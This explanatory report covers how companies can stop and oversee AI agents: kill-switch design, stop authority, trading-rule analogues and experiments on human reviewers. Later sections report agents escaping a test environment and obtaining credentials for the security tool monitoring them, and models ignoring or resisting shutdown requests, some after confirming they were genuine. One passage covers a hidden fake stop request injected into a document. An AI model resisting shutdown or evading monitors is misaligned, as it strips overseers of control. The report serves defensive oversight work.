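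Pipelines connected Piper Alpha to other platforms, including Tartan and Claymore. The approximate times in the table come from *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 p.m. | First explosion. Piper Alpha loses contact with the other platforms |
| 10:20 p.m. | The gas line from Tartan ruptures |
| 10:40 p.m. | Tartan starts to shut down oil production |
| 10:50 p.m. | A second gas line ruptures |
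| 11:00 p.m. | Claymore starts to shut down oil production |
| 11:20 p.m. | The gas line to Claymore ruptures |

The Tartan and Claymore platforms sent their oil to shore through a pipeline that Piper Alpha also used. A valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from the other two platforms flowed backward into the fire. The oil formed a burning pool beneath the gas lines and heated them until they broke.

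The managers of the other platforms knew Piper Alpha had a problem but not how serious it was. They assumed someone would tell them to shut down if necessary, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the Cullen report. The explosion had cut off the people most likely to tell them. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* adds that the other platforms' crews could see Piper Alpha burning but did not feel they had the power to stop production without an instruction from shore.

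Nobody had trained the managers of Tartan and Claymore for an emergency on another platform. Texaco ran Tartan, while Occidental ran both Piper Alpha and Claymore. Sharing an operator with Piper Alpha doesn't seem to have helped Claymore, which began shutting down about 20 minutes after Tartan.

An earlier shutdown might not have saved Piper Alpha. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but that releasing the pressure in the gas lines almost certainly would not, because there was too much gas. They also think the platform was doomed once the first gas line broke, so the managers had about 20 minutes to act. A few unanswered calls to shore could have used up most of that time. The managers needed a standing instruction to stop pumping if they lost contact with a connected platform in trouble, which would have been a lost-monitoring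 trigger carried out by people.

Piper Alpha's crew also waited for instructions. Many went to the accommodation block, as they had been trained to do, and 81 people died waiting there.

The platform's fire pumps could also start automatically, but this put divers near the intakes at risk, so the crew switched the pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water. Diving was so frequent that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time, and after the explosion nobody could get through the smoke and fire to start them. The pumps might not have helped much, because about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit area were blocked. Still, an automatic stop on an AI agent could easily be left disabled in the same way. An engineer might turn it off for an afternoon's maintenance and leave it off for months, so any such override should expire on its own.

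### Giving people stop authority

Stop authority is the right, granted in advance, to halt a system without asking anyone more senior. Duffus and May argue that this right should belong to a named person, because a committee tends to stall when speed matters. They add that AI can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees a pattern. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American banking professionals, about 72% picked either kill switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. The article combines the two answers, so the share who picked kill switch protocols must be lower.

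People sleep, travel and change jobs, so each system needs deputies for the person named to stop it, and a schedule that shows who is responsible at any hour. Many people can have the right to stop a system, but one person at a time should have the duty to do so. Nobody had that duty on the Massachusetts escalator, though every rider was allowed to press its stop button.

The retailer might divide the authority over its purchasing agent like this:

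| Who | What they may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Any buyer who sees orders that look wrong | Suspend new orders for 30 minutes |
| The engineer on call, who has the duty to respond to alarms | Cut off all the agent's credentials |
| The head of procurement, or either of two deputies | Keep the agent off for as long as necessary |
| The automatic control | Stop the agent at a spending limit, or if nobody answers an alarm within ten minutes |

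Restarting the agent should require approval from more people than stopping it, since a mistaken restart can bring the problem back. But if restarting takes a week of meetings, the people authorized to stop the agent will hesitate to do so.

The company also has to promise not to punish anyone who stops a system because they honestly believe it's necessary, even if the alarm turns out to be false. The chief executive should sign the promise, and employees will judge it by what happens after the first expensive false stop. If the engineer who made it gets a poor review or has to explain the lost sales to an angry department head, colleagues will hear about it and wait longer before stopping a system themselves.

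The last row of the table sets the default for when nobody answers the alarm. It might ring the engineer on call for five minutes and a deputy for another five, and then the system pauses by itself. If both miss the call at night, the agent would be idle for a few hours, but without the automatic pause, a faulty agent could keep running until morning. Ten minutes is too long to wait when an agent can spend $20,000 a minute, so the spending limit works separately from the alarm.

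Duffus and May point out that banks usually buy their AI from suppliers, and that a system's named owner has no real power to take it offline unless the contract gives the bank that right. Older software contracts typically don't include it. A company can normally cancel credentials it issued itself, but this may not stop an agent that runs entirely on the supplier's systems. The contract should specify whom to call at any hour, how quickly the supplier must act, and that the company owes no penalty for stopping the system.

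American banks will get little help with these choices from their regulators for now. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models, but the new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The agencies expect banks to rely on their own risk management until more specific guidance is issued.

### The case against easy stopping

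Anyone with the authority to stop a system may stop it by mistake. Suppose 50 employees have that authority and each makes one such mistake every five years. The company will have ten false stops a year, which will cost $2 million at $200,000 each. That is worth paying only if giving 50 people this authority prevents a $20 million loss at least once a decade. With five employees, the annual cost falls to $200,000, but a real problem may go unreported for longer.

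Some outages harm people as well as losing money. If a hospital relies on an agent to schedule urgent scans, stopping it without warning could hurt patients. An agent that stops halfway through a job may also leave a customer charged for an order that nobody will ship. Duffus and May observe that a company has no kill switch in practice if management won't disable a failing system because essential work would stop. The company needs another way to do that work before it can give many people the authority to stop such a system.

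People can also abuse the power to stop a system. An employee who expects an agent to replace the team could stop it at every small error, and a manager could use a stop to win an argument with another department. Outsiders are a more serious danger. An attacker who learned which request trips an automatic stop could send it repeatedly to keep the system offline, perhaps while demanding money. The company should keep the exact thresholds for automatic stops confidential. It should also record who or what caused each stop and check the records for patterns, such as one employee causing most of the stops.

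Frequent stops also reduce trust. Customers will leave a service that is often unavailable. Employees may start using unapproved AI tools, which the company won't have inventoried or arranged a way to stop. Managers tired of interruptions may withdraw the authority to stop a system just before they need it.

These are good reasons to limit how much a stop halts and for how long. A buyer who can suspend only new orders, and only for half an hour, can do little harm by mistake or out of spite, yet such a pause may be enough to contain a runaway agent until the engineer on call responds. The objections are weakest for internal tests like OpenAI's, where no customer was waiting for the result. A company may reasonably let only a few trained staff fully shut down a system that people's safety depends on, because the objections are strongest there.

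The owner of each system should review its false stops every few months, mainly to improve the triggers. If there haven't been any for a year, the triggers may be very accurate, but the owner should also ask the staff whether they would have felt free to stop the system.

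## Designing the kill switch

A person with the authority to stop an AI system needs a mechanism that will stop it. The term "kill switch" suggests a single button, and the European Union's AI Act uses similar language, requiring that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. Perez points out that such rules rarely specify who may stop the system or what counts as a safe state. Of forty AI laws and other governance documents that Perez examined, only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop.

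A kill switch that stops an AI agent in one place can leave it active in another. The agent may have several sessions open, hold logins to a dozen systems, and have work scheduled on machines the company doesn't own.

Financial regulators dealt with a similar problem in automated trading. EU law requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality". *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, says this doesn't have to be one button connected to everything. A firm may use a mixture of switches and procedures, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw all its orders, or any part of them, immediately. This is a sensible goal for AI agents too. The engineer on call should have to make only one decision, and a script or checklist that colleagues wrote in advance should cover the separate switches.

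### Seven places to halt an agent

| What to halt | Speed | Side effects | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Instant, if software checks each action before carrying it out | The agent may try another way to finish the task | Deployer |
| A session | Seconds | Leaves work half done; other sessions and scheduled tasks continue | Deployer, or the vendor of the agent product |
| Credentials | Seconds to an hour or more | Locks out any other program that shares the login | Deployer, or the owner of the system that accepts them |
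| Network access | Seconds | May cut off monitoring too; the agent can still change files on its own machine | Deployer or cloud provider |
| All copies | Minutes with a complete list, days without one | Stops all the work the agent does | Deployer for its own agents, developer for copies of the model it holds |
| The model service | Minutes to hours | Stops every customer's agents | Developer |
| The machines | Seconds to cut the power, hours or longer to recover | Stops unrelated work and may destroy unsaved data and evidence | Owner of the machines |

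The speeds are rough estimates, which a company should replace with times from its own drills. Revoking credentials is the most likely to take longer than estimated. Many systems check a login once and then issue a temporary pass that works until it expires, often an hour later. Cancelling the login does not always cancel the pass. The retailer's purchasing agent, which can spend $20,000 a minute, could spend another $1.2 million in that hour. The retailer can prevent this by issuing passes that last a minute or two, or by having the ordering system check that the login is still valid before it accepts each order.

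Halting all copies takes longest when nobody knows where they are, as OpenAI found in July with its research model.

Only the developer can stop the model service, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require some large developers to keep that ability. A deployer can get much the same result for itself by cancelling its own access key, which cuts its agents off from the model without affecting other customers. This does not stop actions the agents have already requested, so the deployer still needs the other switches.

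The narrower stops are useful only if the company can tell its agents apart. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a page in a trading software product, lets a firm cancel orders for a single customer, account, trader or algorithm. This works because each order carries a label showing where it came from. If five agents share one login, the company can't stop one without stopping all five.

### Design rules from machine safety

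Factories had emergency stops long before companies had AI agents, and engineers have agreed on how these stops should work. The main international standard is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment.

An emergency stop must work at all times and override every other function of the machine. This is easy to get wrong with software, because companies often run a program that restarts any program that crashes, to keep their services available. If an engineer kills an agent, the restart program may start it again within seconds, so the kill switch has to override that program too.

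The kill switch must not disable other protections. In a factory, these include fire suppression and the means of freeing a trapped person. For an AI agent, they would include the activity log and the fraud checks on payments, which should keep running after the agent stops.

Resetting the stop must not restart the machine. After the button is released, someone must make a separate decision to start. Otherwise, an agent that was off for three hours might come back to a queue of 300 requests and carry them all out before anyone had checked them. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, adds that operators may reset a stop only at the device where somebody triggered it, not remotely from a central control room, and only once the hazard is gone. This is probably because a person at the machine can see whether someone's arm is still inside. A company could similarly require the person who stopped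 an agent, or the person now on call for it, to confirm that the problem is over before anyone at headquarters clears the stop.

An AI system should also stop when it loses its control signal. IEC 60204-1 requires machines operated by wireless remote control to stop by themselves if no valid signal arrives within a set time. An AI agent can work the same way if the program that runs it halts whenever a minute passes without fresh permission. Staff can then stop an agent they can't reach by not renewing its permission.

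*Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends that controls for real use fail closed, meaning that the agent stops when the control is unavailable. Programmers often do the opposite by default. The paper's own experiments use a simple switch that the agent's program checks before each action. The switch is outside the agent, so the agent can't turn itself back on, and the program also stops after 50 steps. But if the switch's setting is missing, the program assumes that the agent may run, which is convenient in an experiment but dangerous in a business, where a setting can disappear during a routine update.

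ISO 13850 also requires that a person be able to trigger the stop with a single action, without first weighing the consequences, so designers must make the stop safe to use at any moment. Some software doesn't meet this standard. CQG's page prompts the user to confirm the cancellation and review the criteria carefully, which is reasonable for a selective stop but slow in an emergency. A company could keep those checks for stopping one agent among many and provide a single-action stop for all of them.

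### Stopping halfway through a payment

It is hard to design a kill switch that is safe to use at any moment, because the agent may be in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent is paying a supplier's $8,000 invoice. It has submitted the payment to the company's payment program, which has sent the instruction to the bank. Somebody then presses the switch before the program records the payment in the company's books.

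IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, category 0 removes a robot's power immediately. Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then removes the power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

| Category | The agent's payment | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut off the agent and the payment program at once | The bank pays, but the books show the invoice as unpaid, so somebody may pay it again |
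| 1 | Refuse new payments, finish or cancel this one, record the result, then cut everything off | The stop takes longer, and the agent may use the extra time |
| 2 | Pause the agent but leave its login and its task in place | The agent may resume by mistake |

A manual from motor maker JVL quotes the standard's rule that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. wenglor's *Stop Category* states that category 2 is not for use in danger. Pausing an agent with all its permissions intact is fine while a manager checks an unusual order, but it is a poor response to a suspected loss of control.

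The choice between a category 0 and a category 1 stop depends on whether a half-finished payment is worse than a few more seconds of activity. The choice is easier with an AI agent than with a robot arm, because the model only sends a payment request and a conventional program carries it out. The company can therefore cut off the agent immediately (category 0) and give the payment program 30 seconds to finish its records (category 1). If the program misses the deadline, the company cuts it off too.

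The payment program must not process the agent's queue during those 30 seconds. At $20,000 a minute, the purchasing agent could spend $10,000 in that time. If only the order in progress goes through, the retailer risks a single $500 purchase. The program should also give every payment a unique number so the bank can reject a second attempt to pay the same invoice.

Sometimes the payment in progress is the problem, for example if the agent is paying a fraudster. The program should then try to cancel the payment and finish it only if the bank no longer allows cancellation. The company has to choose this default in advance, because the person pressing the switch won't have time to look up the invoice.

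### What trading firms must be able to do

Trading firms have more experience than most companies with software that can lose money faster than people can react, and the law now requires some of their safeguards. Knight Capital's penalty was for violating one such law, the U.S. market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) emphasizes stopping bad orders before they reach the market. A broker's systems must block orders that would exceed a preset limit, as well as orders that are far too large, badly priced or apparently duplicated.

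The broker must keep "direct and exclusive control" of these safeguards. It can use tools from an exchange or a software vendor, but it may not rely solely on the vendor's assurance that they work. Some firms still do, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the organization that oversees American brokers, describes firms that let an exchange set their limits without giving any input.

The EU's rules include an explicit kill function. Under Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market where it trades. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Other articles deal with what happens around the stop:

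- The firm must be able to shut down its trading system without disrupting the market, and must have another way to manage the orders and positions left over.
- If an algorithm repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that caused it.
- The firm must test its contact procedures, including those for nights and weekends, to make sure that staff with enough authority can reach each other.
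- It must review and test its continuity arrangements, which include the policy for using the kill function, every year.

The kill function alone would have done little for Knight. It cancels orders still waiting to trade, but Knight lost money on orders that had already traded and on the new ones its system kept sending. The limit on repetition would have helped far more, because Power Peg had lost its counter and so kept repeating orders.

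ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A soft block warns a trader, who can override it. A hard block stops the order, and traders may not get around it by changing the limit themselves or splitting a large order into small ones. ESMA expects every firm to have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones. It also expects firms that buy trading software to be able to suspend it unconditionally, without the supplier's consent. A company could use almost the same wording in its contracts for AI agents.

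Exchanges let trading firms cancel an order that has not yet traded, an advantage that most users of AI lack. A company can't take back an email that a customer has already read, so for many agents, blocking actions in advance matters even more than it does in finance.

### Keeping the switch independent

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for more than six hours. The outage shows how a company can lose the means to control its own systems, although it did not involve AI.

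In an account published the day after the outage, Facebook (2021) said that an engineer's command, meant to check the capacity of the company's internal network during routine maintenance, had instead disconnected all its data centers. A bug stopped the tool that was supposed to block such commands from working. Engineers could not reach the data centers in the normal way because the network was down. Their backup connection was down too, and the failure had broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages.

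Facebook had to send people to the data centers. The buildings are hard to enter, and Facebook had designed the equipment to be difficult to modify, even for someone standing next to it. The company still thinks the extra security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may be right for a social network, but the same delay in an AI kill switch would add hours to the time to contain, so a company may want to accept slightly weaker security in exchange for faster access.

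A company can check what its kill switch depends on by listing everything an engineer needs to stop an agent. The list may include the company's login system, its network, a cloud provider's control panel, and the chat program where staff keep the instructions. If the agent can damage any of these, or if one outage can take down both the agent's monitoring and the switch, the company needs another way to stop the agent. This might be an emergency account that does not use the normal login system, with printed instructions and the password in a safe. Attackers may also target this account, so any use of it should set off an alarm.

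Facebook's outage also complicates the rule that loss of signal should cause a stop. Smaller Facebook facilities ran the servers that other computers use to look up the company's internet addresses. Facebook had programmed these servers to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centers, because this usually meant that their own connection was faulty. When the whole network failed, they all withdrew at once, so nobody could reach them even though they still worked.

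A factory machine is usually safest when it's stopped, but some systems do more harm by stopping than by continuing. If a hospital's scheduling agents all halt when they lose contact with one monitoring server, a failure of that server could stop every appointment. The hospital could run two monitoring servers in different places and have the agents stop only if they lose contact with both. It would also need people ready to take over the schedule.

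### How often a switch fails

Most kill switches go unused for months, so one can break without anyone noticing. For instance, an engineer might move an agent to a new server while the switch still points to the old one. A kill switch at OpenAI reportedly failed during the September escape.

Simple arithmetic shows how much testing helps. Suppose a switch breaks unnoticed once in ten years on average, and the company discovers this only by testing it. With yearly tests, the chance of a break in any given year is about 10%. A switch that breaks will do so halfway through the year on average and stay broken for the remaining six months. At a random moment, then, the chance that it doesn't work is about 5%, or 1 in 20. As a formula:

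chance of failure when needed ≈ failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2.

With monthly tests, this gives 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 1 in 240.

The company might add a second switch instead. If the two fail for unrelated reasons and the company tests both on the same day each year, the chance that neither works is about 0.33%. This is slightly more than 5% of 5% (0.25%) because both switches are most likely to be broken just before the yearly test. In practice, some failures will disable both switches, such as a change to the login system they share. If one failure in ten is of this kind, shared failures leave the company without a working switch 0.5% of the time. Separate failures add about 0.27%, for a total of nearly 0.8%.

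| Arrangement | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| One switch, tested yearly | 5%, or 1 in 20 |
| One switch, tested monthly | 0.42%, or 1 in 240 |
| Two fully independent switches, tested yearly | 0.33%, or 1 in 300 |
| Two switches, tested yearly, with 10% of failures shared | 0.77%, or 1 in 130 |
| The same two switches, tested six months apart | 0.42%, or 1 in 240 |
| The same two switches, both tested monthly | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,300 |

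One switch tested monthly is more reliable than two switches that are tested yearly and sometimes fail from the same cause. Testing the two switches six months apart requires no extra tests and almost halves the chance of failure, as long as staff check the other switch whenever one fails a test.

Each test costs money because it interrupts the agent. If a test costs $2,000, testing monthly instead of yearly adds $22,000 a year. Suppose the company needs the switch once every two years, and a failure would cost it $1 million. Monthly tests would then prevent about $23,000 in losses a year on average, which roughly covers their added cost. If the agent could do more damage than that, monthly tests would save well more than they cost.

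One failure in ten years is only an example, and it may be optimistic for AI agents, which companies change constantly. If something breaks the switch once a year on average, a switch tested yearly will be broken more than a third of the time, and one tested monthly about 4% of the time. A company should also test the switch after any significant change to the agent. ESMA's briefing lists changes after which trading firms should consider new tests, and these include changes to kill switch logic.

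The calculation also assumes that a test finds every fault. A test that confirms only that the button sends a signal will miss an agent that is still running under a second login. Staff should finish by checking that the bank, the ordering system, and anything else the agent acts on are receiving nothing more from it.

### When the system can reach the switch

This arithmetic assumes that a switch fails at random, for reasons unrelated to the emergency. That assumption may not hold if an AI system, or an attacker who controls it, can change the switch. The switch may then pass every monthly test and still fail in an emergency. A second switch will not help much if the same stolen password gives access to both. A figure like 1 in 2,300 therefore measures only protection against accidents.

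Schlatter and colleagues found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models interfered with shutdown in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. A kill switch should work whichever view is right. The agents that OpenAI was testing in July obtained credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm about them, so a company should assume that a capable agent may obtain anything its permissions leave within reach.

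The most important protection is to give the agent no access to the kill switch, its own permissions, or its activity log. Companies can overlook this when they use AI coding agents to maintain their servers, because the kill switch software may be on those servers. A person should approve any change to that software. The company can also hire outside testers to look for ways an agent could disable the switch, since a routine drill won't reveal them.

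A stop should not rely on the agent's cooperation either. The most obvious way to stop an agent is to type "stop", and it usually works. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models 63,000 times by inserting stop requests into recordings of agents' work. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. Across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time on average. The worst result was 11.7%, from Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the sets. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on, saying they wanted to finish the task. In two of the three sets, most agents that failed to comply kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

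Results were generally worse when the models had no signature to check. On one set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went from complying every time to ignoring 23% of requests. Other models obeyed requests they should have ignored. When the researchers hid a fake stop request in material the agent was reading, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, so anyone who could send such an agent a document might be able to switch it off. The tests measured only how the models replied to a request, and some of the models already have successors, but the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rates. A typed request is convenient for ending ordinary work, but in an emergency the company should cut off the program, the credentials or the machines.

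Developers are also trying to make models more likely to accept shutdown. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models and invited comments for six weeks. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the draft requires that models never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorization, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. If the code succeeds, stopping these models will be quicker and tidier, but a company will still need a kill switch that works when a model doesn't comply.

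### Models that nobody can recall

A developer's kill switch can't stop a copy of its model on somebody else's computer, whether the developer published the weights or somebody stole them. A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can only remove them from its website, warn users, and ask other sites to take them down. Anybody can download Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest rate of ignoring stop requests in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. Its developer could publish a better version but could not make anyone switch to it.

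Publishing a model's weights therefore can't be undone, so the decision needs approval beforehand from people who understand this. A developer can reduce the risk by first offering the model as an online service for several months, since it can still withdraw the model if serious problems appear. This trial won't reveal every problem, because people who later download the weights can modify the model and remove its safeguards.

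A company that deploys a downloaded model has the advantage that no supplier can withdraw it without warning. The company also controls every switch in the table except the model service, which it doesn't use. But it has to find all its own copies, and an engineer may have copied the weights to a laptop for an experiment without adding them to the inventory. The company should record each copy and limit who can make new ones.

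### Whether containment matters more

Some security specialists think companies rely too much on kill switches. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, argues that companies should rely instead on containment, which means limiting what a system can reach and do. ISO 13850 supports part of this view. It treats an emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards and forbids using one as a substitute for them, so a saw with an emergency stop still needs a blade guard.

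A kill switch also helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. Hemingway recounts a story from another programmer's blog about a research system of four AI agents. Two of them sent each other messages in a loop for eleven days, while every automatic check showed the system was healthy. The company found out when it received a bill for $47,000. At the average rate of spending, a hard limit of $500 would have stopped the loop automatically in about three hours.

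For the retailer's purchasing agent, too, a limit would save more than a faster switch. If the agent ran out of control for an hour, a switch that worked in one minute instead of ten would save $180,000. Limiting the ordering system to ten orders a minute, enough for the rush before a holiday, would save $900,000, so the retailer should put the limit in place first.

Containment limits apply every day, even when the agent is working perfectly, and a company that sets them too low will lose much of the agent's value. A kill switch disrupts little until somebody tests or uses it. Containment can also fail, as it did in July, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment and the company needed a way to stop them.

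How a company uses its switches should depend on why containment failed. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and a planned series of stronger measures for systems that work against the people trying to stop them, since such a system can adapt to each attempt. Gruetzemacher is writing about global catastrophes, but the distinction is also useful in a company. A spending limit is enough for an agent stuck in a loop. If an agent appears to be evading its controls, staff should move quickly to broader stops, such as cutting its network access and shutting down all its copies.

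Software companies now sell products for controlling agents. Salesforce, for example, says that administrators can monitor and deactivate the agents that customers build on its Agentforce platform. Deactivating an agent on one platform does not by itself undo what the agent has started elsewhere or cancel credentials that other companies issued.

Buyers should not accept the vendor's word, which is also the SEC staff's advice to brokers. Before signing, a company can ask the vendor to stop an agent in the middle of a test payment, with the normal login system switched off. The company's own staff should time the stop and watch the receiving account for an hour afterward to see whether more money arrives.

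## Making human override work

Human override is a person's power to reject, reverse or take over an AI system's action while the system is running. It is enough to handle most of an agent's mistakes without a kill switch. Someone can refuse a payment, cancel an order or finish one task by hand while the agent carries on with the rest. But a company can't assume that people will use this power when it matters. In three recent experiments, people supervising AI agents let through about 40% to 86% of the actions or errors they should have stopped.

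### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, or review its work afterward.

| Arrangement | Suits | Breaks down when |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Rare actions that could do serious or permanent harm and can wait | Requests arrive faster than anyone can think about them |
| Watch and intervene | Work in which harm builds up slowly enough for a person to notice and react | The agent is too fast, or nothing goes wrong for weeks |
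| Review afterward | Frequent, small actions that the company can still undo | The harm is immediate, or the deadline for undoing it passes first |

The choice depends more on the action than on the agent. At its busiest, the retailer's purchasing agent places one order a minute, so a buyer who had to approve every order would have no time for anything else. If suppliers ship the next morning, the buyer can instead review the day's orders in the evening and cancel the bad ones. If the agent runs out of control and places 40 orders a minute, a person would have a second and a half for each, so only the automatic limits can help. The database agent's mass deletions still need a person's approval beforehand.

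People who use agents heavily tend to shift from approving actions toward watching the agent work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt it more often.

### Why people miss errors

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of experiments and traces people's failure to catch automation errors mainly to attention. People check an automated system less when they have other work to do (complacency). They also defer to its advice (automation bias), so they miss problems it didn't flag and follow advice that is wrong. Both affect experts as well as novices. Practice alone doesn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so a company that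 responds to every missed error by retraining the reviewer will probably keep missing errors.

Having too little to do may be just as bad. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload is low. If they are right, someone who watches a reliable agent all day will be poorly prepared when it fails.

People also lose the skill they need to judge the work. One programmer interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said that the AI made work faster but that "my coding skills are getting rusty".

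Even an alert expert can't judge an action without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they sometimes gave up reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

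### The argument that oversight rules give false assurance

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and policy documents that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse by creating false confidence in flawed systems. According to Green, the policies also shift blame for errors from the leaders who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

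People sometimes trust a system too much. Police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. But overriding the system often made things worse too. American judges regularly overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. There are exceptions. In one evaluation Green cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of an algorithm's errors.

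Most of this research deals with predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where nobody knows the right answer at the time. Employees may do better at overseeing some AI agents, because an error such as a duplicate payment is easier to recognize. Green's remedy still applies to these agents: an organization should have evidence that its human oversight works before relying on it, and should not adopt the system without that evidence.

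### Experiments with people supervising agents

The largest recent experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

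Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. The company also found that serious, unrequested harm was more common in manually approved sessions than in those with the automated check (6.3% versus 2.4%). However, it looked only at sessions its safety systems had flagged, and users may choose different modes for different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

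Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic tests. The instructions had warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8).

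A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed openly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task had come between the failure and the defect. These numbers are too small to show how quickly vigilance fades, though they fit participants' reports that failures brought their attention back.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

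| How participants gave permission | Excess actions blocked | Requests to answer | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| An AI model checked first and passed on doubtful actions | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Set their own rules in advance | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds |

In the second arrangement, the model asked its users about all seven excess actions, and they still approved almost half. Participants who wrote their own rules mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 81% of the rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements. Some of the excess actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so a few of these approvals were reasonable. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment.

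Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw plain descriptions and had only 18 actions to consider, but the tasks and the people differed too much to be sure.

All three experiments were artificial, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds in most research on the subject. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead followed 400 people through 11,429 real reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. But the reviewers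 whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which looks more like habit.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

A company with thousands of agents can't have people watch them all, so it uses software to pick out the sessions worth checking. Suppose its agents run 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

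- False alarms: 1% of 99,990, or about 1,000.
- All alarms: 1,000 + 9 = 1,009.
- Share that are real: 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 1 in 112.
- Review time at five minutes each: about 84 hours a day.

The company would need four reviewers on duty around the clock, and each would see less than one real alarm per eight-hour shift. If they recognized 60% of the dangerous sessions, about as well as Yan's best group did, the company would stop 5.4 of the 10 sessions. If they did as badly as Anthropic's testers, it would stop about one.

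A second check can remove most of the false alarms before a person sees them. The table is based on the assumption that this check is as accurate as the first monitor.

| Arrangement | Dangerous sessions flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| An independent second check of every alarm | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 1.5 hours |
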